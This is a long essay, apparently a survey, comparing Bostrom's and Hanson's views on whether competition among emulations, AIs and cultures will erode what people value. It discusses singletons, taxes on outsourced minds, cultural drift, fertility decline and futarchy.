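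The scenario depends on whether splitting minds into modules would be profitable. Bostrom points to a large economic literature on a related question, which began with Ronald Coase's 1937 work on why firms exist when a business could buy every task separately on the market. Coase answered that finding, bargaining with and supervising outsiders is expensive. Assembling a mind from separate modules may be expensive for similar reasons. If a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit the same executive module, whole minds may outcompete assembled ones. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to expect it. The design of human minds may be best only for minds built from neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to other brains by fast links.

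Bostrom gives less support for the claim that the efficient arrangement would lack consciousness. The comparison with corporations shows that people usually assume such systems feel nothing, but a tightly connected system of modules might resemble a brain more than a company. Nobody can settle the matter without an accepted account of what makes something conscious. This uncertainty is enough to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, which was Bostrom's purpose in 2004, but it gives little idea of how much people should sacrifice to avoid the danger.

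### Work and nothing else

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the winners are still conscious. He suggests that much of the meaning in human life comes from enjoying things such as humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting for their own sake. The desire for them used to help people reproduce, but it might not in future. The fittest workers might do only drab, repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

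Ten years later, he described in more detail how such workers might live. An employer could start a fresh copy of a well-rested emulation each morning and delete the copy in the evening, which might cost less than letting it sleep. The worker would remember graduating top of the class, taking a holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech. Employers would have selected workers who aren't bothered by the thought of being deleted that night. Work that requires a long memory, such as writing a book, would need longer-lived workers.

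Bostrom says nobody knows how such a worker would feel. He notes that people around the world rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderately happy minds are productive, but what worked for hunter-gatherers may not work for edited minds. If owners can adjust an emulation's mood directly, they will choose whichever mood earns the most. That could be joyful eagerness, in which case the emulation economy might be "quite paradisiacal", or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, in which case the result could be much worse than any poverty in history.

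He also thinks it would make little difference whether these workers were legally free. A free worker on a subsistence wage could buy only the necessities that an owner would give a slave. Investors could even select workers who would give back any surplus they received. Hanson disagreed in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter. He said that a low wage does not make someone's life like a slave's. Emulations would have no hunger, pain or sickness unless they wanted them, and their surroundings would look very luxurious to us. Another participant replied that workers who cared about luxury would lose to workers who cared only about the job. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

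Hanson's reply gives reason to think physical misery is less likely, and Bostrom agrees that emulations could cheaply have beautiful surroundings and freedom from disease. But the reply doesn't address the whole scenario, because a comfortable worker who has no friends, never plays and isn't curious about anything outside the job has still lost most of what Bostrom wants to preserve.

### Whether art could survive as a signal

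People danced, joked and told stories long before there was contraception, so the mismatch between modern life and evolved desires can't explain why they do these apparently useless things. One explanation is that such behaviour shows off qualities that are hard to see directly. A large tail is so hard to grow and carry that only a healthy peacock can manage one, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthier mates. A good joke may similarly show a quick mind. If so, art and play might survive competition because they are useful to those who practise them. Even consciousness might survive as a sign of some other ability.

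Bostrom finds this hard to rule out but gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas emulations would reproduce by copying. Advanced minds would also have easier ways to prove what they can do. A bank considering a loan relies on account statements much more than on the applicant's watch. Similarly, a future auditor might test a mind in simulated environments or read its source code. False claims would still be hard to get past the auditor, but an honest applicant would need much less effort than for a grand display. If an audit took an hour and convinced employers as well as a symphony that took six months to compose, minds that composed to get work would fall six months behind.

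Displays can also be worthless or harmful. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Young men in gangs risk their lives to look tough. Even if future minds do compete through display, he says, their displays could be more like the croaking of a toad than the song of a nightingale.

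*Superintelligence* extends these doubts to play and happiness. Young animals play mainly to learn skills they will need as adults, and an emulation can start life with those skills. Cheerfulness may have evolved because it made people look healthy, well connected and confident, which made them popular. If future workers no longer needed to impress one another, selection might stop favouring cheerful ones.

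The argument about auditing is strongest for abilities, which a mind either has or lacks on the day of the test. Loyalty is harder to check because it can change later. Hanson later suggested that groups will keep treating certain things as sacred to show who is on their side. This suggestion withstands Bostrom's objection if minds remain partly hidden from one another. But if scanning could prove that a mind was permanently committed to an alliance, as Bostrom thinks possible, it would not need a shared love of music to show its loyalty, and less art might survive.

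### Losing everything or losing ground

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake. Competition could defeat them in two ways. Their rivals might gradually obtain all their resources, and they would die out. Or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

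Eudaemonic agents could become much richer even as their share of total wealth falls. Suppose they begin with 99% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by only 2% a year because they spend part of their time on friends and music. Their rivals own the other 1%, which grows by 3% a year. The two groups are equally rich after about 470 years. After 1,000 years, the eudaemonic agents own less than 0.6% of the total, although they are about 400 million times richer than when they started.

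Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could stop much more powerful rivals from taking their property indefinitely. Even if they could, he says, the outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. This is a judgement about what the universe should contain. Someone who cared only about how the original families fared would find little wrong with an outcome that made those families 400 million times richer.

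Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom makes clear that he cares about the total resources eudaemonic agents hold, not their share. He wants that total to be as large as possible, or at least to stay above zero. Robots that owned property but felt nothing could reduce the eudaemonic agents' share and still be welcome if they made the economy so productive that the eudaemonic agents ended up with more. A falling share is a loss only if the rivals take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had.

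### Changing what pays

Some people might accept this outcome because they think the fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. Bostrom replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think that was good. Others might regret the outcome but think it inevitable. He replies that although evolution made human beings, no principle prevents them from interfering with its future course.

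One option is to try to stop non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Success is doubtful because, as Bostrom argues earlier, minds change as they learn and acquire new abilities. He suggests a partial safeguard he calls a "safety pact". Before altering its own mind, an emulation would authorize a trusted copy to reverse the alteration if the copy judged that it had gone wrong. But ruling out every unwelcome development might require banning all experiment and social change, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

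Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves, give up leisure and outsource their thinking if it helped them multiply. Keeping out new variants would achieve nothing if these people's copies could take over anyway, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people. He concludes that prevention can help only slightly, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

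He therefore turns to what he calls modifying the fitness function, which means changing the conditions that determine who leaves more successors or gains more resources. Laws already do this. For example, jailing cattle thieves makes stealing a poor way to support a large family, when it might otherwise be a good one. Bostrom rejects the complaint that his policy would help "the weak and unfit", because social rules partly determine who counts as strong.

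A ban on outsourcing would be simple, but it would also stop the outsourcing that does the most good. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds. He also considers limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own, banning the most dangerous types of these agents, and protecting everyone's property more reliably.

The growth rates above give an idea of the tax required. Let rivals' wealth grow at a rate *g* and eudaemonic agents' wealth at a lower rate *h*. An annual levy on the rivals' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, holds the latter's share steady at *s* when the levy is

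t = s(g − h)

If the wealth of eudaemonic agents grows by 2% a year and that of other agents by 3%, a levy of half a percent keeps the eudaemonic agents at half of all wealth. The economy then grows by 2.5% a year, whereas without the levy its growth would approach 3%. That loss of growth is modest if nobody else is competing with this economy.

### Why markets would not do it unaided

Bostrom gives three reasons for thinking that individual choices would not be enough without a tax. An economist might otherwise see no need for one, since people who value music and friendship can spend their own money on them, and governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now.

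Bostrom warns that property rights may fail. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize what others own, or gradually influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Each side might steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what someone already owns, and most of space has no owner, so a race to colonize it would favour whoever sacrificed the most to win.

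Values may also fail to last. Some eudaemonic agents will change their minds or have offspring who want other things. The eudaemonic population will then shrink unless at least as many agents move in the opposite direction. Secure property rights wouldn't help if heirs no longer cared about what their ancestors wanted to protect.

The remaining reason is the free-rider problem, in which everyone would like someone else to pay. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to guarantee that eudaemonic life exists in the distant future, and that the guarantee would cost $50 million, half of what they would pay together. If a $50 donation raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that increase is worth a hundredth of a cent to the donor. So each person sensibly spends the money on something else, and nobody funds the guarantee.

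Property rights would give thrifty people some protection from their neighbours' choices, as Bostrom explained in 2014. He imagined clans that begin with different amounts of wealth and choose their own policies. Some spend everything and become poor. Others save but reproduce without limit until their members barely survive. Clans whose capital grows faster than their numbers can become richer per person, as long as nobody redistributes their wealth to the clans that reproduce faster. In the long run, however, the clans that save the most, which Bostrom calls "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge", would own most of the economy while hardly enjoying any of their wealth.

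### Why he thinks only a singleton would work

A single country could tax outsourcing and subsidize worthwhile lives, but Bostrom objects that selection would then operate between countries. Suppose two countries start out equally rich, and one adopts the half-percent levy and grows by 2.5% a year while the other grows by 3%. After 1,000 years, the country with the levy has less than 1% of their combined wealth. Among emulations, this could happen very quickly. The country's leaders might also foresee the decline and abandon the policy long before the country fell behind.

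This argument assumes that favouring eudaemonic lives slows growth, which is reasonable here because if such lives were the most productive, competition would favour them without intervention. It also assumes that a country that falls far behind eventually loses its independence or gives up favouring such lives. That would depend on how well a small power could defend itself against a much larger one, which Bostrom doesn't examine in detail.

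Bostrom considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a general war over resources. They could make treaties, unlike plants and animals, for which ecologists would usually expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out. Alliances would probably include both eudaemonic agents and others, and if minds could prove that they had committed themselves permanently, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate guarantees from the eventual winners. The winning alliance could then enforce laws on everyone and would be a kind of singleton. Bostrom thinks it would be better to create a singleton without the war, which would waste resources and lives and might end in extinction.

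In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specified that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can effectively control major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. He allows for many forms:

- a democratic world government or a world dictatorship;
- a superintelligent machine, or a greatly enhanced human upload, that nobody can challenge;
- a stable alliance of leading powers;
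- a moral code that spreads to everyone and enforces itself;
- a set of values that all sufficiently advanced cultures come to share independently.

The moral code would tell its followers to treat fellow followers better than outsiders. Once enough people had adopted it, the rest would have a selfish reason to join. A singleton could also leave most of life alone. A machine might enforce a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. But a government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could control its own distant colonies by sending only settlers who deeply wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on. It could delay settlement until it knew how to ensure this.

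This broad definition makes Bostrom's conclusion easier to accept but less informative. If universal agreement on values counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton could control evolution" nearly means that only effective global coordination can solve a problem of global coordination. Someone can agree with that and still think that any singleton people could build would be too dangerous.

### The hedges and the danger of permanent oppression

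Bostrom said at the start of the 2004 paper that he was not predicting either scenario, and he wrote at the end, "We do not know that a dystopian scenario is the default evolutionary outcome." He added that even if it is the default, and even if only a singleton could prevent it, what people should promote now is a separate question. A singleton would reduce some risks and might increase others, including the risk of an oppressive regime becoming global and permanent.

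He explained this danger more fully in 2005. When a country today adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, other countries can invade or put pressure on it, and reformers can point to better societies abroad. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of these remedies would be available, and if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. Better surveillance or mind control might also make rebellion impossible. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could maintain different societies within its borders, but a bad one would have no reason to.

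He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations, and reliable lie detection could make wider agreements easier to enforce. He noted that cryptography might work against centralized control. This forecast leaves open whether a singleton would be good.

### The case restated in *Superintelligence*

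Most of *Superintelligence* is about a single AI that becomes powerful enough to control the future. In chapter 11, Bostrom considers what would happen if several powers emerged instead. He repeats the outsourcing scenario, the doubts about signalling and the criticism of faith in evolution, often in nearly the same words. He adds that pleasure and pain might disappear even if minds remained whole, because an explicit list of goals may motivate an artificial mind better than feelings do.

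The chapter serves a different purpose from the 2004 paper. Bostrom argues that competition among many AIs would not guarantee a good outcome and would add new coordination problems. He is responding to people who might hope it would be safer than one all-powerful AI. He devotes less space than in the paper to taxes and subsidies, and much more to how a singleton might arise after the first superintelligent machines.

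One possibility is a second technological leap. If machines do research thousands of times faster than people, a power only a few days ahead could make a decisive breakthrough before its rivals catch up. Another is that organizations could grow far larger than they can today. Bostrom cites Carl Shulman's argument that selection among emulations would favour "superorganisms", groups whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the whole. Such a group would need less supervision and have less office politics. Shulman observed that a state could staff its police with copies of one loyal emulation and use them to protect a liberal constitution or impose a permanent tyranny.

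The powers might also agree to unite. Bostrom considers the usual obstacles to treaties that would benefit everyone. Each side fears that the others will cheat, and much of the activity a future treaty would cover could take place inside computers, hidden by encryption. Lie detectors would help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat and then have the memory of giving the order erased. Somebody would also have to punish any cheating that inspectors detected. The parties could jointly design an agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any of them, but such an agency would effectively be a singleton.

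They would still have to divide the gains. A machine that could irrevocably bind itself, and prove that it had, might announce that it will reject any deal that gives it less than 99% of the benefit. Others would have to accept 1% or get nothing, unless they had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers. Bostrom hopes that a shared idea of fairness would settle such disputes, and he sees no clear reason for bargaining to delay an agreement for long. If the parties never agreed, one side might win a war, or the conflict might continue without end.

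In 2004, Bostrom argued that people might have to create a singleton to save what they value. By 2014, he was describing several ways one might form whether or not anyone intended it. On the later view, global control is more likely, but there is less assurance that whoever holds it will favour eudaemonic lives.

### What Bostrom has written since

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave another reason for global coordination. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, such as an easy way to build a nuclear weapon at home. He argued that a world exposed to such inventions would need far more effective policing and far stronger global governance to be safe, but he did not claim that our world is certainly exposed to them or that people should build such powers now. The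 remedy is similar to the one for slow changes in values, but the paper is about sudden destruction.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would give life meaning if superintelligence went well. The book supposes that people develop the technology safely and govern it well. Hammerton (2024) points out in a review that humanity has already dealt with the moral and political challenges in this scenario. The book is therefore not evidence that Bostrom now thinks global coordination is easy or unnecessary.

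In his most detailed recent proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggested that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities at roughly human level or above. The companies would have shareholders around the world and operate under rules set by the government of the country where they are based. This looks very different from a world authority, though states could add international agreements as far as these were desirable and feasible. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the companies' property rights, and would offer rival states something better than exclusion.

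Bostrom doubts that a project run by the United Nations would win support from those now in power, or work fast enough to compete. He prefers to rely on property law because it already exists and people are used to obeying it. This brings him closer to Hanson, who also expects established law to protect people from more capable agents. Bostrom described this approach as "basically the status quo" and said he was not proposing it with very high conviction.

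The old worry about competition still appears in the paper. Bostrom says that if several companies develop AGI, one may refuse to make a product it considers harmful, but another may make it anyway. He treats this as a reason for anyone who wants developers to have much influence over the results to favor a single leading company, or very few. He does not choose between one company and several.

The following year, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when launching superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they can expect to live another 40 years without it and 1,400 years if it succeeds and cures ageing. If the launch carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

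(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. In more detailed versions of the model, the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full use, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

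The calculation counts only the interests of existing people, so it leaves out most of what Bostrom feared in 2004. If non-eudaemonic agents filled distant galaxies a million years from now, it would count almost none of the loss. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that any overall judgement would have to include other important factors. Bostrom says there that he has left an analysis based on existential risk for later work, which he might never do.

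Bostrom now gives more weight to what governments and investors would accept, and less to designing a single authority, at least for the period in which people develop AGI. He has not withdrawn his argument that local control of evolution fails, and he does not answer it in either the 2025 proposal or the 2026 calculation. Even among companies with shareholders around the world, selection would still favour those that spent least on anything other than competing, unless governments could agree on limits for all of them.

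## Hanson's later worry about cultural drift

For most of his career, Hanson advised people to accept changes in values that nobody had chosen. Around 2024, he began to treat one kind of change, which he calls cultural drift, as a grave danger. In cultural drift, shared norms change in maladaptive directions because selection among cultures is weak. He explained the idea in *Beware Cultural Drift*, an essay for the magazine Quillette, and has returned to it in many posts and interviews. In a 2024 talk he said he was "scared" and that "there's going to be hell to pay", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online summary. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an outside assessment, quotes a passage in which he promises to stay loyal to the people he loves but says he can no longer be loyal to his culture.

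Shortly before the fifteenth anniversary of *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson asked how he had come so close to this view in 2009 and still missed it. He had seen that the modern world had less cultural variety and weaker selection, and that people behaved less adaptively as a result. But the subject of delusions had distracted him, and he hadn't noticed that norms were also changing faster within each culture. He was comparing the present with the distant past and the distant future, so he gave little thought to how things might get worse during the dream time. He also hadn't considered how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

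### Why he thinks selection no longer corrects mistakes

Hanson thinks cultural evolution, more than raw intelligence, let humans outdo other animals. The interviewer who introduced *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* summed up his view by calling cultural evolution a superpower that people have since broken.

Hanson explained what he means by drift in an April 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. Some changes follow a program that selection produced long ago, as when animals behave differently in winter or in a crowd. Others happen because cultures that work better replace cultures that work worse. He calls everything else drift. This is broader than the biologist's meaning because it includes any change, random or not, that no process tends to make adaptive.

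Hanson says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of cultures, since each peasant community was more or less its own. Many adopted bad norms, but they lived near subsistence and faced frequent epidemics and invasions, so a community that made many mistakes soon lost out to others. Today there are only a few large cultures, which are rich and seldom fight wars, so they hardly ever die out. Hanson adds that elites around the world increasingly share one culture, which welcomes variety in food, clothes and holidays but not in basic values about family, gender or religion. Meanwhile, technology keeps changing people's surroundings, so norms that used to work may stop working, and the norms themselves change within a single lifetime.

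Biologists use a formula called the Price equation to separate the effects of selection from other causes of change. A simplified version shows how Hanson's conditions work together. In each generation, the average adaptiveness of a set of cultures changes by

bV − d

where *V* is the variance in adaptiveness among the cultures, *b* is how much each extra point of adaptiveness raises a culture's relative success, and *d* is the number of points the average culture loses through changes in its norms or surroundings.

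Suppose cultures typically differ from the average by 10 points, so that *V* is 100. If each point raises a culture's success by 1%, selection adds one point per generation. If the average culture also loses half a point per generation, the net gain is half a point. If cultures instead typically differ by only 5 points, and each point raises success by only 0.5%, selection adds just an eighth of a point. The average then falls by three-eighths of a point per generation, even though no culture makes more mistakes. If norms and surroundings also change twice as fast, the average falls by seven-eighths of a point. These numbers are invented, but they show why people inside a culture might notice nothing unusual while it declined.

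Some ideas and habits still spread within a culture at the expense of others, but Hanson doesn't think this selection is enough. In his 2024 talk, he argued that selection between species does more for adaptation than selection within them, and that the same holds for cultures. A norm can spread through a whole society because it makes individuals look good, even if the society would be better off without it.

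### Companies as small cultures

Large cultures are few and hard to study, so Hanson uses companies as a smaller example. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson (2025) says that firms last less than 20 years in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that most fall out because their cultures go bad. Chief executives have great power to fix a bad culture and would make a lot of money by doing so, but about two-thirds of their programmes to change it fail. He thinks the average quality of firms' cultures stays high only because new firms with good cultures keep appearing.

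Hanson told Jim Rutt that a firm is roughly the size of the societies in which humans evolved, so people should be better at managing a firm's culture than a civilization's. If well-paid executives who can fire almost anyone usually fail at this, the leaders of a whole society have little hope. Rutt, who has turned around two companies, said that changing a culture had mostly meant replacing staff. In one case he replaced about 100 of 110 people within a year, which no government could do to a country.

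One reader suggested regression to the mean as another explanation. Firms get into the index partly through good luck, which doesn't last. This could explain why so many drop out, but not why rescues fail, since a firm that has had bad luck should tend to recover. Changes in technology and in what customers want could explain both, without any decay in culture. The company evidence is stronger support for Hanson's claim that cultures are hard to repair on purpose than for his claim that they go bad by themselves.

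### What falling fertility shows

Hanson's main evidence is that people are having too few children to replace themselves. Replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few children die. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) reports that fertility is below replacement in nearly all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Japan, Canada, Greece and Italy are among those with rates below 1.5, and South Korea, Singapore and China are at or below one. At one child per woman, 1,000 people have about 500 children, 250 grandchildren and 125 great-grandchildren.

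Fertility in the world as a whole now seems to have fallen below replacement as well. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *The Luxury of Children*, says this happened for the first time in 2025. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes a more cautious judgement that humanity is "likely" below replacement as of 2026. Population keeps growing for a while after fertility falls because many young people have yet to become parents. Fernández-Villaverde expects world population to peak around 2055.

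Hanson regards cultural drift as the underlying cause, and Kearney and Levine's explanation is fairly similar. They argue that parenthood has become less central to adult life as norms about work, parenting, gender and leisure have changed and people have found more things to do. They call this "shifting priorities" and think it explains more than the costs or policies of any particular period.

Fernández-Villaverde puts more weight on economics. He describes children as a former necessity that has become a luxury, and in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026) he attributes the decline to modern conditions that make childlessness cheap and a third child expensive. If he is right, people's values may not have drifted. They may want children as much as their great-grandparents did but face a higher price.

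The recent decline in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and many rich countries now have higher fertility than many poor ones. This pattern counts against Hanson's 2021 suggestion that people behave maladaptively because they feel rich. It fits his later picture of a single world culture whose norms reach poor countries before wealth does, but it also fits Fernández-Villaverde's view, since richer people can afford more luxuries.

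Hanson could answer that the economic explanation doesn't refute his main point. If selection among cultures were strong, the surviving cultures would be those whose norms made up for the higher price of children, as the norms of some religious groups do. That is a reasonable reply, but on this account low fertility shows that most cultures have failed to adapt to new conditions. It doesn't show that their deepest values have drifted, and it provides little evidence about whether other modern norms are maladaptive. Hanson has also pointed to rising mental illness, deaths from drugs and the rejection of nuclear power, but these are much less directly connected to long-run reproduction.

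### Who would replace us

Hanson expects falling fertility to correct itself as groups that favour large families outgrow the rest, and he fears this correction. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson (2026) wrote that our civilization will likely fall and be replaced by others, such as ones built by descendants of today's Amish and Haredim. The Amish are a Christian group who limit their use of modern technology, and the Haredim are strictly Orthodox Jews. Both have large families and keep their distance from the surrounding culture.

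A commenter on one of Hanson's posts called an Amish takeover extremely implausible, a naive extrapolation that would fail after a few decades. The projection depends mostly on how many children each woman has and what share of those children stay in the group. The table starts with an imaginary group of 500,000 people and assumes 25 years per generation.

| Surviving children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Time to reach 8 billion |
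|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 times | 260 years |
| 6 | 50% | 1.5 times | 600 years |
| 3 | 85% | 1.28 times | 1,000 years |
| 6 | 30% | 0.9 times | never |

The reader is right that a date for the takeover would mean little, because modest changes in either number shift it by centuries. Small insular groups also rely on the society around them for hospitals, defence and much of their trade. As they grew, they would have to provide more of these themselves, which could expose them to the ideas they now avoid. But the forecast would fail completely only if every such group stopped having large families or lost most of its children to the outside world. Hanson's old argument about selection for resistance to outside influence makes this less likely, since the groups that remain will be the ones that were best at keeping their young.

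Hanson would regret the outcome even though it would be adaptive. He writes fondly of the intellectual world he has known all his life, in which clever young people discuss big questions in the abstract and then influence policy. He hopes to "save a lot" of it by compromise. Otherwise the same thing might happen again to whoever comes next. In October 2026, he warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

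### Whether reason already does the job

Many people would say that modern norms changed for good reasons. Reformers argued that slavery was cruel or that women should be able to vote, and they persuaded others. If so, people now improve norms through argument, as selection once did, and it matters less that selection is weak.

Hanson doubts that this describes most changes. Hanson (2024) concluded in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that reason is not the main cause of the rapid change in norms. He told Rutt that big changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and the winners then tell everyone why the result is good. He has no strong opinion about most particular changes, but he guesses that a thousand unchecked changes will do harm overall, just as a thousand random edits to a working program would.

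He also argues that the changes are returning people to the habits of foragers, who lived as equals and settled matters by talking until they agreed. In his account, farming forced people into hierarchy and strict tradition, but since the industrial revolution, wealth and safety have let them go back. To test this, he asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each as a move towards forager or farmer ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% of those since 1926 were towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that and 37% from 1400 to 1726.

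This is suggestive but weak evidence. The models chose the changes they scored, and "forager" and "farmer" are loose categories that leave much to judgement. Hanson quotes an anthropologist who believed that people were egalitarian more than twelve thousand years ago, and one reader asked how anyone knows this. If the result is right, "drift" is a slightly odd name, because a trend that goes one way nine times out of ten has a definite cause. By Hanson's own definitions, a return to forager ways when people feel rich might count as an old program, though selection shaped that program for small bands and not for a world of billions.

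Another reader accepted much of Hanson's argument about the limits of reason but thought those limits depend on circumstances. The reader said some people can reason fairly well about the long-term effects of social change, but most people don't hear from them. Hanson's own remedies also assume that some people can do this, since they would reward people for judging long-term effects correctly.

### How Hanson would steer culture

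Hanson mentions two ways to bring back the old kind of cultural evolution. Civilization could collapse until life is as harsh as it was centuries ago, or the world could break up into many small, insular societies. He considers these terrible or infeasible. He prefers to steer culture deliberately, which would require better knowledge of how to manage cultures, more competent government, and values that give more weight to adaptiveness.

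His favourite proposal uses futarchy, a form of government he invented in which citizens vote on how to measure success and the government uses betting markets to choose policies. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on how high the measure will be if the policy passes and how high it will be if it doesn't. The government adopts the policy if the bets point to a better result with it than without it. Traders who judge correctly make money, so knowledgeable people have a reason to take part.

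Hanson would give perhaps 30% of the measure to a long-term goal that a collapsing civilization couldn't reach, such as having a million people live in space, measured by the date this happens. The other 70% would cover ordinary wishes such as peace, income, respect and leisure. If traders expected a policy to lower the ordinary part by 2 points and raise the long-term part by 6, the total would change by 0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × 6, or +0.4, and the policy would pass. With a weight of only 20% on the long-term goal, the total would change by −0.4 and the policy would fail. Hanson suggests using early test markets to help choose the weight.

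Hanson wants the goal to be sacred, something people are proud to suffer for, because he expects voters to abandon a mundane goal once it requires sacrifices. Few people care much about the adaptive success of their society as such, but many might care about space or about curing death. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, a March 2025 interview, he noted that ancient civilizations spent up to a quarter of their output on monuments such as pyramids. He would practise on companies first, with employees, customers and investors betting on how a firm's policies affect its culture and how its culture affects its share price.

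The weak point is that citizens set the measure of success, and Hanson expects their values to drift. If a later generation decides that space is a vanity project, it can vote to drop the goal. A rule that prevented this would hold values fixed by force, and one reader pointed out that a device for locking in values would work equally well for people who want few children. In 1971, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed a science for designing more adaptive cultures. Hanson discussed the plan under the title *Skinner's One Ring To Rule Culture*, an allusion to Tolkien's ring, which gives its owner power over everyone else.

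*Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy* (Halberstadt 2026) discusses a narrower idea of Hanson's, about fertility alone. As Halberstadt describes it, parents would receive a share of the taxes their children later pay, in place of state pensions, and could sell that share for cash. Halberstadt objects that the median American voter is 52 and would not give up a pension, and that many people would think it shameful to profit from their children. He suggests that governments instead sell the share to companies at each birth and give the parents the proceeds. This might raise the birth rate, but it would not address cultural drift, which Hanson blames for lowering it.

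Hanson also thinks capitalism could solve the problem if people let it run everything, including government and the raising of children, because firms that choose badly go bankrupt. He admits that most people hate this idea. However, competition between firms already governs most of the AI industry, and he has become a little more optimistic, provided that AI with broadly human abilities, or emulations, arrive before civilization falls. That condition looks fairly easy to meet, since world population may not peak until the 2050s. But one reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people.

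### How this changes the dispute with Bostrom

Hanson used to reassure people that values had always changed without anyone being in control. He now says that past changes happened under strong selection and present ones don't, so the past doesn't guarantee that present changes will turn out well. Bostrom had given a very similar reply to people who trust evolution because of its record, arguing that the conditions behind past progress may not last.

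The two men now agree that an uncontrolled process threatens the future and that people should act deliberately to prevent it, though Hanson had once been sceptical about such action too, in a post titled *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*. But Bostrom wants to restrain competition so that it doesn't eliminate what people value, while Hanson wants to restore it, or find a substitute, before weak selection ruins the societies that hold those values.

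Bostrom also judges values by what people would value on reflection, whereas Hanson judges them by whether they are adaptive. If a society thought carefully about family size and decided that one child was enough, Bostrom would have no objection in principle, but Hanson would call the decision maladaptive. Bostrom would object to the outcome he describes in which workers prosper because they care only about the job. Hanson might be sorry about those workers, but he would not call their values maladaptive.

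Hanson attributes the appeal of Bostrom's kind of worry to forager instincts. He describes the usual forager view as the belief that people must coordinate to stop dangerous competition from undermining shared human values, which is close to a summary of Bostrom's 2004 paper. Forager bands had to unite against members who became too powerful, and Hanson thinks people with the same instincts now over-regulate firms, nuclear power and AI. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken, since forager bands may have been right to unite against bullies.

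Several of Hanson's readers have objected that adaptive doesn't mean good. One cited nuclear weapons, which help the nations that have them but endanger everyone. Another asked what a culture should adapt to when competing cultures keep changing the environment that selects among them. This reader said that selection shapes the result the way a river shapes a canyon, without aiming at anything.

Hanson's proposals partly meet this objection, because he asks for more respect for adaptiveness, not total devotion to it. Even admirable values won't influence anything for long if they cause their holders to die out, which is a good reason to be adaptive enough to survive. But how much is enough depends on the competition. A society that gave 30% of its attention to the long term and 70% to peace, income and leisure might do well against today's rivals and still lose ground to one that gave up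 leisure altogether. Bostrom made the same objection to any single country taxing its most competitive members, and it applies equally to Hanson's futarchy.

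## Whether what people value can survive competition

A society that gives up leisure should outgrow one that keeps it, if the two are otherwise alike. Bostrom's fear for eudaemonic agents rests on the more general claim that people who care about anything besides competing will devote resources to it and fall behind as a result. The most hopeful reply is that they may lose nothing if they compete as hard as anyone while the competition lasts, and only afterwards use what they have gained for leisure, art or other people's happiness.

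### Competing now and spending later

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), denied that evolution favours selfishness. He imagined one person who wants to fill the universe with happy people and another who wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist would be foolish to start by making people happy while his rival took everything within reach. Instead, the altruist would gather resources just as eagerly, or join with others to stop the rival, to have a reasonable share to use later.

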